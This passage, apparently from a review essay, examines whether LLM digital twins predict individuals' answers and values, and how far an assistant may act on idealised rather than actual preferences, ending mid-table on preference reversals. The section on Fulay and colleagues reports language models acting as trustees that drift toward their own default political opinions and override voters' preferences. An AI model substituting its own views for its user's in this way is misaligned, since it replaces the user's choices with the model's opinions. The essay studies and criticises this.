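*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins on mostly new questions. The study started from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. In an earlier test, twins with these answers had already reached 71.7% accuracy, or about 88% of the human retest benchmark, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026).

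Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, invited the same people back for 19 further studies. Between them, 1,784 people gave answers on 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to share an article or apply for a job. Twins running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered the same questions. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

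If Amina answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The researchers also calculated a correlation across people for each outcome, which is high when the people who gave higher answers have twins that also gave higher answers.

| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
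| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| None, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Hundreds of personal answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 over no information and by 0.002 over demographics, and the second difference is too small to distinguish from chance. All the scores look respectable because a scale with two ends limits how wrong a prediction can be. If people's answers were spread evenly from 0 to 100, guessing 50 for everyone would score 0.75, slightly more than the twins did. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with predicting personality scores from people's writing, where models often had a low average error even though their predictions stayed close to what they would predict for anybody.

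Personal data did more for the correlation, but 0.20 is still low. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

Correlation can improve without accuracy improving. Suppose Amina rates her guilt about care homes at 4 out of 7 and her sister rates hers at 2. Twins given only the sisters' demographics, which are similar, might answer 3 for both. Twins given full data might answer 5 for Amina and 3 for her sister. The second pair ranks the sisters correctly, but each answer is still wrong by one point. A company deciding whom to send an advertisement could use that ranking. Amina's assistant mostly needs an accurate estimate of how guilty she feels, and comparing her with her sister doesn't help much with that.

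Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several Gemini models including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on the Twin-2K-500 answers. None did better overall than GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down, which reached a correlation of 0.23. Correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer would look better to other people. The digital twins tended to give the better-looking answer. A question about who should look after an ageing father probably has such an answer.

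### Five distortions

The megastudy also describes five systematic differences between twins and people. Park and colleagues looked for them again with Opus 5.5, and some had shrunk or reversed when the twins had both the interview and the survey answers.

Peng and colleagues found that the twins were too much alike, a distortion they call insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the twins' answers differed from the person's own by 0.252 of the scale, but from those of a model with no personal information by only 0.175. Opus 5.5's twins were instead closer to the person, giving the same answer as the person 73% of the time and the same answer as a model with no personal information 64% of the time.

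Stereotyping is a related problem. In the megastudy, twins with over 500 answers were closer still to twins with only demographics, with a difference of 0.132. If Amina's twin did this, it would answer as a typical religious woman of her age and income, even if it had plenty of evidence that she is unusual. Park and colleagues' twins agreed with the person 3.6 percentage points more often than with a demographic prediction. But they still exaggerated how closely attitudes follow political ideology. The average correlation was 0.38 for these twins and 0.26 for people. GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake when Ma and Powell asked it to predict attitudes.

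Twins were also less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and for people whose political views or religious attendance were far from moderate. Peng and colleagues call this representation bias. With Opus 5.5, the differences by education and income fell to under three percentage points, no larger than the differences in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers. The difference by religious attendance was 3.9 points, compared with 2.7 for twins that had only demographics. So if Amina is very observant, richer data may help her assistant less than it helps other people's.

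Compared with their human counterparts, the megastudy's twins also gave answers that were more trusting of people, more favourable to paying taxes for everyone's healthcare, and less opposed to hiring by algorithm and targeted advertising. Peng and colleagues call these biases "pro-human" and "pro-technology", though the twins also rated ideas lower for coming from humans. Opus 5.5 showed almost no overall lean to the left or right, but that test didn't cover attitudes to technology. If Amina's twin had the megastudy's pro-technology bias, its answers might favour putting cameras in her father's flat more than hers would.

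Finally, the twins' answers were too rational and too well informed. They reflected knowledge of fees and surcharges that most people had never noticed. They also didn't reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding a third, clearly worse option changes which of the first two people choose. Yet the twins showed a strong effect when Peng and colleagues repeated a famous experiment on default options, but didn't in a new experiment on defaults. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the famous experiment.

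More data did not fix this in Park and colleagues' study. Their participants played five games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The twins' average error was between 0.27 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever information they had. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices when they played again gave an error of 0.21. The twins' errors are a problem for an assistant that will spend Amina's money, because these games were the only part of the comparison in which a generous answer cost participants money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people describe their values but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

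### Which part of an answer do twins miss?

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, divide an answer into parts to find out what twins get right:

answer = average answer + general tendency + response to this question + noise

Suppose Amina rates the statement "children should look after their parents at home" at 82 out of 100. The average rating is 55. Amina agrees with most statements a little more than other people do, which adds 5. She feels strongly about this one, which adds 25. On the day of the survey she is annoyed with her father, which takes off 3.

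A single answer can't show how much of the 27-point difference from the average is lasting and how much is noise, so Ahn and colleagues used the Twin-2K-500 questions that people had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. They set aside the average answer to each question and worked out how much each remaining part of the answers contributed to the variation between people.

| Part of the difference from the average | Share of the variation | How much of it the twins recovered |
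|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% | about a third |
| Response to the particular question | 54.8% | about a tenth |
| Noise | 38.8% | none, since it is unpredictable by assumption |

The first two rows add up to 61.2%, so most of the difference between people's answers is stable, but the twins' predictions captured almost none of that stable part. In the megastudy and three other datasets, predicting the average of other people's answers was more accurate than using the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

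The twins' predictions captured something specific to each person. In the megastudy, the best model's predictions accounted for 4.4% of the variation in how people differed from the average. When Ahn and colleagues matched each person's predictions to somebody else, that figure fell to almost zero.

They also checked whether the missing information was in the data. A simple statistical model with the same records predicted 15.4% of the variation in the Twin-2K-500 answers, compared with 5.3% for the language model. The comparison favors the statistical model, which had also learned from other participants' answers to the same question, but it suggests that language models leave some useful information unused. The records also have limits. When Peng and colleagues trained a standard machine-learning model on up to 650 people's answers to each megastudy question, the correlation between its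 predictions and the remaining people's answers stayed below 0.29.

In the megastudy, training a model on human answers made the twins more like real people as a group, but made each twin a worse match for its own person. The spread of the twins' answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, while the question-specific variation they recovered fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7.

Success depended heavily on the question. The twins recovered about a quarter of the question-specific part on ten questions about people's own support for policies, but less than 1% on 29 questions outside that policy task.

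### Do newer models do better?

The megastudy's models all date from 2025, so the figure of one tenth may be too low for current ones. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on a Dutch panel that surveys the same people year after year. The models read the earlier answers of 500 people and predicted their answers to different questions in 2023. With no personal information, GPT 5.4 chose exactly the right answer 48% of the time. The best setup that used people's earlier answers ran on Gemini and was right 54% of the time. Accuracy varied little by gender, age or type of household, but was lowest for people with unusual patterns of answers.

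Opus 5.5 did much better than this in Park and colleagues' study, with a kappa of 0.40 on social and moral attitudes. A model that gives everybody the same answer gets a kappa of 0, however popular the answer is, so this score reflects real knowledge of individuals. But the data may explain more of this success than the model does. Opus 5.5 matched about four percentage points more survey answers than GPT-4o had, but Park and colleagues could no longer distinguish the two models' performance after correcting for how much each model's answers varied between runs. The newer model may have done better mainly because its answers were more consistent.

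Their twins also had the person's answers to closely related questions, which many others lacked. In HugAgent, Li and colleagues similarly found that an interview helped far more when it was about the right topic. Opus 5.5 is the most capable model in any of these studies, but stronger ones have come out since, so nobody should treat its score as a limit. Still, an assistant that lacks evidence about Amina's view of care homes will probably gain more from asking her about them than from an upgrade.

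### Survey answers and context

The 54.8% shows that people respond to particular questions in ways their general tendencies don't predict. This isn't evidence for the holism of reasons, because people whose values never change with context would produce the same pattern. Amina, for example, might always give great weight to tradition and little to career success, while her neighbour does the reverse.

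| Difference from the average answer | Question about tradition | Question about careers | General tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| Neighbour | −20 | +20 | 0 |

Each of these people is average overall, so all of the difference between them counts as question-specific. Yet two fixed numbers per person would describe their values completely. To test holism, researchers would have to vary the situation while keeping the consideration the same, for instance by asking about care at home with and without a sister nearby.

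Ahn and colleagues' method could even hide the effect of context. If Amina answers a question about her father in an ordinary week and again in a week full of deadlines, her answers may differ for a good reason, but the method would count the difference as noise. Test-retest consistency has the same weakness when used as a ceiling on accuracy. It limits models that have no information about her week, but a model with access to her calendar might in principle predict her second answer better than her first answer does.

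Survey answers are also different from values. Ahn and colleagues' example of a question-specific response is someone who likes jazz and dislikes cilantro, and few people would call either preference a value. Some of the questions came from experiments on judgement and bias. Even when a question is about values, the answer doesn't show the person's reasons, so a twin could predict all of Amina's answers and still explain her badly to her sister.

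The result counts against assistants that rely on a general description of their user. A personality profile or a list of demographic facts mostly describes what sort of person someone is, but most of the stable differences between people in this study were in how they answered particular questions.

### Sounding like someone and judging like them

Twins can also hold conversations, and a good impression might persuade people that a twin knows someone well. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of this called the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden players and has up to ten minutes to decide which one is someone they know. The game sets a topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, to prevent questions like what someone got for their last birthday.

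The researchers built a language-model system to imitate one of themselves, using ten years of that author's messages, and recruited 20 of the author's friends and colleagues as interrogators. When the system played against a friend pretending to be the author, interrogators chose the system as the real author in 7 of 10 rounds. When it played against the real author, they chose correctly in 13 of 20. Neither result is distinguishable from guessing. With 20 rounds, the true rate at which people pick the author could plausibly be from about 43% to 82%. The system also modelled only one person, who had helped to build it and had an unusually long record of messages.

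Wellyanto and colleagues describe an experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which current methods of imitating a person failed to fool judges who knew that person, but did far better with strangers. Extra training on the person's messages captured their everyday style best, while searching the messages for relevant passages worked better for opinions and preferences. An assistant that can imitate Amina's jokes and punctuation may therefore be no better at choosing a carer.

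Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated conversation from judgement more directly in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* They used recordings of strangers who had talked by video for at least 25 minutes and then rated how much they liked each other. They built an AI twin of each of 710 people from that person's other calls, using the open model Qwen3.8-27B. The twins then held simulated first conversations in the same 355 pairs as the real people.

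The twins' ratings after these conversations had a correlation of 0.28 with how much the real pair liked each other on average. The same model did only slightly better, at 0.32, when it read the real conversation. But when Ye and colleagues asked which of the two people had liked the other more, the twins were right in only 53% to 54% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The twins also gave lower ratings than people did, averaging about 4.4 out of 7 compared with 6.0.

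Telling a twin how its person usually rated others raised the twin's average to 5.7, but the twin then relied too heavily on that information. Training twins to talk more like their owners didn't help, and in a second, exploratory round it made the predictions worse. These twins often repeated whole sentences, so the result may reflect the training method more than personal style in general.

Ye and colleagues mention speed-dating research with a similar pattern. Most of the variation in attraction was specific to the pair, and questionnaires that people filled in beforehand couldn't predict it. An assistant interviewing carers for Amina would have the same difficulty. It might correctly predict that she would have a pleasant conversation with a carer, but not whether she would trust that carer with her father.

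### Are relatives any better?

People already rely on imperfect models of one another, as when a patient can't speak and a relative has to say what treatment the patient would want. Researchers have tested relatives by asking them to predict patients' answers to hypothetical scenarios. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, which compared 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and their relatives or other proxies. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that the proxies were right 68% of the time, and that proxies chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies involving dementia and similar conditions, reports a median accuracy of 71%, with a range from 33%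 to 100%.

These scores can also be high without much insight into the individual. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of hypothetical strokes, proxies agreed with patients 76.5% of the time, but kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. In one scenario, proxies were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so a stranger who always answered yes would have been right 97.5% of the time.

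The review of 16 studies found no significant improvement in accuracy from discussing the subject beforehand. *I Wish I Knew* cites evidence that such discussions make proxies less likely to answer "I don't know", but no more accurate. Some smaller studies are more encouraging. In one of the dementia studies, relatives predicted better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher.

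Some relatives seem to predict wrongly because they act as trustees, choosing what they think is best for the patient, even when researchers want a delegate. In one survey, 78% of proxies said they focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Accuracy improves when researchers specifically tell relatives to answer as the patient would.

The relatives' 68% isn't comparable to the 69% that Opus 5.5 scored with an interview. Patients mostly accepted or refused a treatment, so a coin toss would be right half the time, while many survey questions have more than two options. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, published in June 2026, suggests that AI may be more reliable than relatives, but says that research hasn't yet shown whether it predicts patients' wishes better or worse. A fair test would ask a twin and a relative about the same patient, focusing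 on treatments that some patients want and others refuse.

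## Should an assistant follow a person's actual values or idealised ones?

An assistant that predicted Amina perfectly would predict her mistakes too. If a carer charged £900 a week and Amina misread the contract as £900 a month, the assistant would make the same mistake and sign. Her sister would stop her from signing, and Amina would be grateful. But her sister might also think that Amina would be happier if she worried less about what her faith requires, and Amina would not be grateful if her sister acted on that.

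In both cases the sister puts what Amina would want in some better state ahead of what Amina wants now. Many philosophers and economists defend a version of this approach, but they disagree about what the better state is.

### How wishes go wrong

The simplest problem is that a person may not know the relevant facts. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. But it is in box B. Handing him box A does what he asked but hardly helps him. A helper who knows all this could tell Fred, give him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him learn to be more careful. So knowing what Fred would want if he knew the facts doesn't settle what the helper may do.

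People also make choices in moods that have little to do with the choice. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Being hungry today is a poor reason for wanting a chocolate bar next week. If Amina asks for a care home place at eleven at night, after a quarrel with her father, her request may also be a poor guide to what she wants for him next month.

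Addiction is a harder case, because the person may know all the facts and have had years to think about them. A smoker who wants to quit also wants a cigarette, so an assistant that follows his actual wishes still has to choose between them.

### Ideal advisers

An assistant that gave people whatever they would want for themselves if fully informed would sometimes fail them. Someone going to the cinema should look up when the film starts, but a fully informed version of her would already know and have no wish to look it up. This example comes from a LessWrong forum post co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88. To avoid this problem, philosophers ask what the idealised person would want for the actual one, as if advising her.

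In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagines an adviser who starts out as the actual person, then gains unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete, vivid knowledge of his body, mind, history and surroundings. The adviser makes no mistakes about how to achieve his goals. He then considers what he would want himself to want if he were back in his actual position. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. His adviser, Lonnie-Plus, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, although Lonnie would find them distasteful.

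Railton thinks the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances, not because the adviser, Lonnie-Plus, recommends them. Lonnie-Plus just knows all of those facts. This is convenient for an assistant, which can't consult Lonnie-Plus but might notice that Lonnie has spent all day in the sun and bought nothing to drink.

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) uses a similar adviser to explain what people have reason to do. The adviser has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. This includes looking for a set of desires that fit together and support one another, which may mean adding some and dropping others. Smith also expects fully rational people to agree about what to want in the same circumstances.

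In later work, Smith shows why the idealised person should advise and not just set an example. A squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat. His fully rational self would go and shake the winner's hand, but the actual player is so angry that he might hit the winner with his racket if he got that close, so a good adviser would tell him to leave the court.

Smith seems to give the adviser more freedom to revise a person's ends than Railton does. If Amina's sense of duty fitted badly with most of her other desires, Smith's adviser might drop it to make her desires more coherent. Railton's adviser could drop it only if knowing more facts, or imagining them more vividly, changed what she wanted.

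### "True" preferences without the errors

Economists have tried to turn the idea into something they can calculate. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", argue that people often make choices they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Preference purification is the attempt to work out what people would have chosen under those conditions. It assumes that their preferences would then be consistent and would not depend on how the options were presented.

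One method discards choices people made while their attention or reasoning was impaired, and keeps the preferences that are stable across the rest. Another adjusts the choices mathematically. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor treating an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits a model of how people actually choose to those answers, with one number for how heavily the patient weighs losses and others for how the patient distorts probabilities. The doctor then replaces these numbers with the ones an ideally consistent person would have, and uses the result to choose a treatment. An assistant could apply the same procedure to years of its user's choices without the user noticing.

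### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky makes a more ambitious proposal, that a superintelligent AI serving humanity as a whole should act on what people would want under four main conditions. He did not intend it for personal assistants.

| If people | Yudkowsky's illustration |
|---|---|
| knew more | Fred asks for box B |
| thought faster | after another week's thought, someone sees a much simpler way to reach a banana |
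| were more the people they wish they were | Fred gives up his plan to kill Steve, because his real motive is hatred and he believes that hatred never justifies killing |
| had grown up further together | the prediction includes people's influence on each other, not just what each would become alone in a padded cell |

The AI should act only where these predicted wishes converge and different people's wishes agree. People's own wishes also determine which of their desires should count, so Fred could ask for his hatred to be left out.

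Yudkowsky also puts strong limits on when an AI should act on its predictions of what people would want. A prediction has "spread" if it could easily have come out differently, "muddle" if the person's wishes contradict each other, and "distance" if the result would be hard to explain to the person as they are now. All three should weaken a recommendation to do something much faster than they weaken a warning against doing something. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand, the AI shouldn't make everyone eat it, but it should perhaps stop people from destroying the cheesecake they have. When the predictions become too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

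Yudkowsky sets a much tighter limit for people helping each other. A helper should do only what a friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting what others would accept and too fond of interfering in their lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him.

### Can one adviser compare different lives?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel doubts that anyone could know what an ideal adviser has to know. Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one can make it impossible to judge another fairly. Suppose Amina's adviser has to compare ten years of looking after her father at home with ten years of visiting him on Sundays while her career flourishes. The adviser would have to live the first life, forget it, live the second, and then remember both. That process might drive the adviser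 mad, and remembering the years of care alongside a successful career is not much like having had only those years.

Sobel has two further objections. A person's outlook changes with time, so Amina would have a different adviser for each stage of her life, and they might disagree. An adviser used to near-perfection might also find an ordinary life so limited that it seemed not worth living, much as people might think their own lives would not be worth living if they had a severe brain injury.

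crazy88 and their co-author reply with a model inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI simulates many versions of a person, developed from different starting points and along different paths. These versions form a parliament that votes and makes trades. No member needs to live more than one life, so nobody needs amnesia, and voting gives the different voices a way to reach a decision. The post concedes that no member could compare every life and that the last objection may still stand. It also points out that philosophers who define a person's good need a definition that works in every case, while an AI needs only a reasonably accurate estimate.

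That seems right about AI, but a parliament also needs a voting rule, and the result can depend on which rule it uses, as it did for Amina's ordinary and busy weeks. Idealised Aminas could split in the same way, and they couldn't work out which rule to use by learning more about care homes.

### Why should Amina take the advice?

Connie Rosati questions the adviser's authority. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about. An Amina who knew everything might care about things that don't matter to the actual Amina. Beaulieu (1997) examines Rosati's further claim that these theories identify people with their current motives, although someone's ideal of who they want to be may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that ideals are themselves motives, so the adviser can take them into account. Sarch (2010) examines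 five of Rosati's arguments that something can be good in itself for people only if they are capable of caring about it, and concludes that all five fail.

Beaulieu's reply matters for Amina because one of her ideals is to be a daughter who honours her father, and an adviser who ignored that ideal would not be advising Amina as she is. However, the reply only guarantees that the adviser starts with this ideal, and the adviser might drop it once fully informed.

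Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, raises a similar problem with an example about music. David is miserable in a foreign country and about to listen to dull news on the radio, unaware of a music festival near his flat. If he already loves music, he would obviously benefit from hearing about the festival, but only because of a taste he has now. If he would love music only after gaining the adviser's experience, it is unclear why going tonight would be good for him, since he might feel nothing there. Railton has a partial answer, because the adviser takes account of the actual person's tastes and ability to acquire new ones. An adviser who knew David would be bored could recommend something else.

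Even with a correct theory of what is good for Amina, her assistant would still need her permission to act on it. Sarch may be right that Amina can benefit from things she could never care about, but she can still refuse them, just as a patient can refuse a treatment that would work.

### Is there a consistent person underneath?

Purification has an earlier problem, because there may be no underlying preference to recover. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, students choosing between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had already received the mug, and were deciding whether to sell it, valued it at $7.12. Already owning the mug seems a poor reason to more than double its value, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

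Infante and colleagues argue that economists who look for a person's "true" values are imagining an inner rational agent, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Nobody has explained how such an agent would form its preferences. To see whether better reasoning would produce consistent preferences, they imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. They give Joe the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi. This improved Joe knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better, he may still feel like taking the more prominent one, and that would break no rule of reasoning. He could make up a fixed preference to satisfy an economist, but that wouldn't mean the ordinary Joe had it all along.

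The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends purification as a way of measuring welfare and denies that it needs an inner agent. He describes someone who cares about her health but sometimes binges on sugar and immediately regrets it. Her concern and regret seem enough to show that she would choose fruit if she were rational. In their reply, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) accept that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise, but they still think his example depends on an inner agent.

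Hausman seems to have the stronger argument, since a purified preference could simply be the one a person would have after the smallest changes that made their attitudes consistent, rather than something hidden in the mind. But several changes might be equally small. If Amina has favoured the carer on ten days and the spare room on ten others, she could become consistent by always favouring either one. Even a clear majority of days for the carer would not settle the matter, because on the few days she favoured the spare room, she might have just talked to her father. So the assistant may have no way to tell which of her preferences is the error, whether or not we assume an inner agent.

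### Who chooses the idealisation?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was attracted to the view that people should value what their idealised selves would value, but came to doubt that it gives anyone a single authoritative answer. One reason is indeterminacy. Amina might end up with different values if she read a great deal of theology and then spent a year working in a care home than if she did these things in the opposite order. Railton's account faces the same problem. He suggests that philosophers could build up to full information through a series of small changes in belief if the order makes no difference, which he admits is "a big 'if'". An adviser who knew everything would also need a mind so unlike Amina's that she might not understand its advice, and she couldn't easily tell whether it had discovered something important or gone badly wrong.

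The theory also becomes circular when we ask which method of idealisation is right. If Amina chooses the method using her present views, the theory treats those views as beyond criticism, although she may be mistaken or undecided about how to reflect. If she must use her idealised views, she first needs to know how to idealise them. Her idealised self's approval of the method is not enough to justify it, since a successfully brainwashed person might also approve of the brainwashing.

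Carlsmith's last worry is that the theory makes people too passive about their own values. Suppose Amina has acquired all the relevant information and asks what to do about her father. Under the theory, she should do whatever a fully informed Amina would choose. But she is now that Amina and hasn't chosen yet, so she has to make a decision instead of predicting one. Carlsmith therefore treats idealised selves as possible advisers, whose authority depends on how far the actual person decides to trust them.

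Idealisation can still be useful. Carlsmith accepts that different idealisations may agree on a lot. For example, almost any better-informed Amina would reject a care home that neglects its residents. An assistant could rely on such agreement, just as it could rely on a ranking that all of her utility functions share. But her idealised selves may well disagree about whether her father should move in.

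### Correcting a mistake or replacing an end

Telling Amina the real fee seems very different from acting as if she had already given up her religious duty, even if she would give it up after years of reflection. One explanation is that the first changes her beliefs about the means, while the second changes her ends. In a comment on crazy88's post, Yudkowsky describes how an AI might use this distinction by separating a person's basic values from their beliefs about the world, substituting its own more accurate beliefs, and working out what the person would then decide. For example, someone who reaches for a glass of bleach because they think it is water would choose water if they knew what was in the glass.

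This works for the bleach but does not reliably protect Amina's faith. She may think she has to care for her father because God commands it. If the assistant doesn't believe in God, substituting its beliefs for hers could remove the duty as easily as it corrects the fee. An assistant that believed in God might give her secular neighbour duties that the neighbour doesn't recognise. And if Davidson is right that an interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together, the assistant may not be able to separate them cleanly.

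Infante and colleagues offer a stricter test, in which a choice counts as a mistake when it goes against an objective ranking that matches what everyone can be assumed to want. They accept that people make mistakes when they buy energy, because rival suppliers sell exactly the same product and customers often fail to choose the lowest bill. They contrast this with a two-year-old's wish for more chocolate. A parent may be right to refuse, but the child does want the chocolate and would enjoy it, and calling the wish a mistake would only make the refusal look less paternalistic. The carer's fee passes this test because it can be ranked by price, but the choice between a carer and the spare room has no such ranking.

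Yudkowsky's rule for friends is less strict, since it requires only that the person would readily agree. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, proposes a related limit within the theory of ideal advisers. He argues that what the informed self can reasonably want a person to want depends on what it could reliably convey to that person. The adviser should therefore not base its advice to Amina on a change of desire that it could never justify to her.

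| Case | Would the change serve her present aims? | Does an objective ranking show a mistake? | Would she readily agree if told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina misreads the fee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She asks for a care home after a quarrel | Perhaps | No | Perhaps, by morning |
| A smoker who wants to quit asks for cigarettes | It would serve one aim and frustrate another | No | She may agree and still want one |
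| Amina would drop her duty after years of reflection | Not this one | No | No |

All three tests put the fee and the religious duty on opposite sides of the line between correction and replacement, at least while the assistant leaves Amina's religious beliefs alone. The line is therefore principled, although the cases in the middle are unclear. Ready agreement is probably the most useful test for an assistant, because the assistant doesn't have to imagine the answer. It can tell Amina that the fee is weekly and see whether she still wants the carer. If she does, it has no further mistake to correct. If the smoker had asked the assistant last week to refuse her cigarettes, it would have her permission to do so, which no theory about her ideal self provides.

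Agreement is good evidence only if the assistant hasn't manufactured it. A persuasive enough system might talk Amina out of her faith in a month and then report that she agreed. The test should therefore use the standards she holds before anyone tries to change them.

A defender of ideal advisers could object that if Amina would later see ten years of sacrifice as a waste, ignoring that seems as unkind as letting Lonnie drink the milk. But the milk would defeat Lonnie's own aim of feeling better, whereas Amina wants to do her duty and might see the loss of her faith as a misfortune rather than a discovery. The assistant can tell her that some carers regret giving up their jobs, which she may want to know, but it shouldn't let the values she might come to hold override the ones she has now.

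### What models do when they act as trustees

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested what happens when a language model judges people's interests for them. They used GPT-4o to invent 100 American voters with varied backgrounds, incomes and politics. Four models then voted on policies for each voter. Some policies were contested, such as higher immigration and universal healthcare. Others concerned five subjects on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination.

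As a delegate, a model simply predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well a "yes" and a "no" would serve that person, now and in the future, and voted for the option with the higher total. Fulay and colleagues calculated the total in two ways. The first used a score for each of six consecutive five-year periods, numbered from 0 to 5:

*U* = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + α³*u*₃ + α⁴*u*₄ + α⁵*u*₅

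The second used only one short-term and one long-term score:

*U* = α*u*(short) + (1 − α)*u*(long)

In both formulas α lies between 0 and 1. A high α gives the future more weight in the first formula and less in the second.

The choice of α, which reflects how much somebody thinks Amina's future should count, can decide the vote. Suppose a model considers a new tax to fund care for old people, and gives Amina a short-term score of 30 for "yes" and 50 for "no", with long-term scores of 80 and 60. Under the second formula, an α of 0.8 gives "yes" 40 and "no" 52, so the trustee votes against the tax. With the same scores, an α of 0.2 gives "yes" 70 and "no" 58, so it votes in favour.

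On questions where experts agreed, trustees that emphasised the long term usually agreed with the experts more than delegates did. Averaged across the models, delegates supported restricting carbon emissions for 75% of the voters, and trustees did so for nearly 100%. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which on average agreed with the experts less as a trustee than as a delegate. Its answers on tariffs and modified food changed with the wording of the question.

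On contested policies, the trustees moved towards the models' default opinions. Fulay and colleagues measured these opinions by asking each model whether it would support each policy, without describing any voter. The table gives the share of votes on contested policies that matched them.

| Model | As delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
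| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

The default opinions were mostly liberal, so Republicans' votes changed most. Their agreement with the defaults on contested policies rose from 19% to nearly 62%, while agreement among Democrats fell from 92% to 86%. Agreement also rose from 54% to 76% among voters earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% among those earning over $100,000.

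Fulay and colleagues present this as a trade-off between better-informed decisions and bias. Their results also fit the simpler explanation that a trustee drifts towards the model's default opinion on every subject. Those defaults matched the experts on all five subjects where experts agree, so a drifting trustee would look wise on vaccines and biased on immigration without having reasoned any better about one than the other. To separate these explanations, researchers would need subjects on which a model's default is wrong and the experts are right.

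The voters were also fictional, so nobody could check whether the delegates had predicted them correctly, whether the trustees had served their interests, or whether the voters would have wanted a trustee at all. Newer models may have different opinions, or separate them better from their judgements about other people. But the two larger models changed their votes between roles more than the smaller ones did, so greater capability may not solve the problem. There is no expert consensus on whether a daughter should take in her father, so a trustee's estimate of Amina's long-term interests in that decision could easily be the model's own opinion about work, family and religion.

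## What if a person's values change or are settled only by choosing?

An assistant could keep its own opinions out of Amina's decision by relying on hers, if she has any. The methods described so far are all ways of finding something that already exists, whether in her notes, her choices or the judgement of a better-informed Amina. But she may have no settled view about her father's care until somebody asks her or she decides.

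### Answers that depend on the question

Psychologists who study preference construction argue that people often work out a preference only when they have to state it, and that the way someone puts the question helps to produce the answer. The classic evidence comes from Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They showed people pairs of bets like this one:

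| | Win | Lose | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Bigger prize | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

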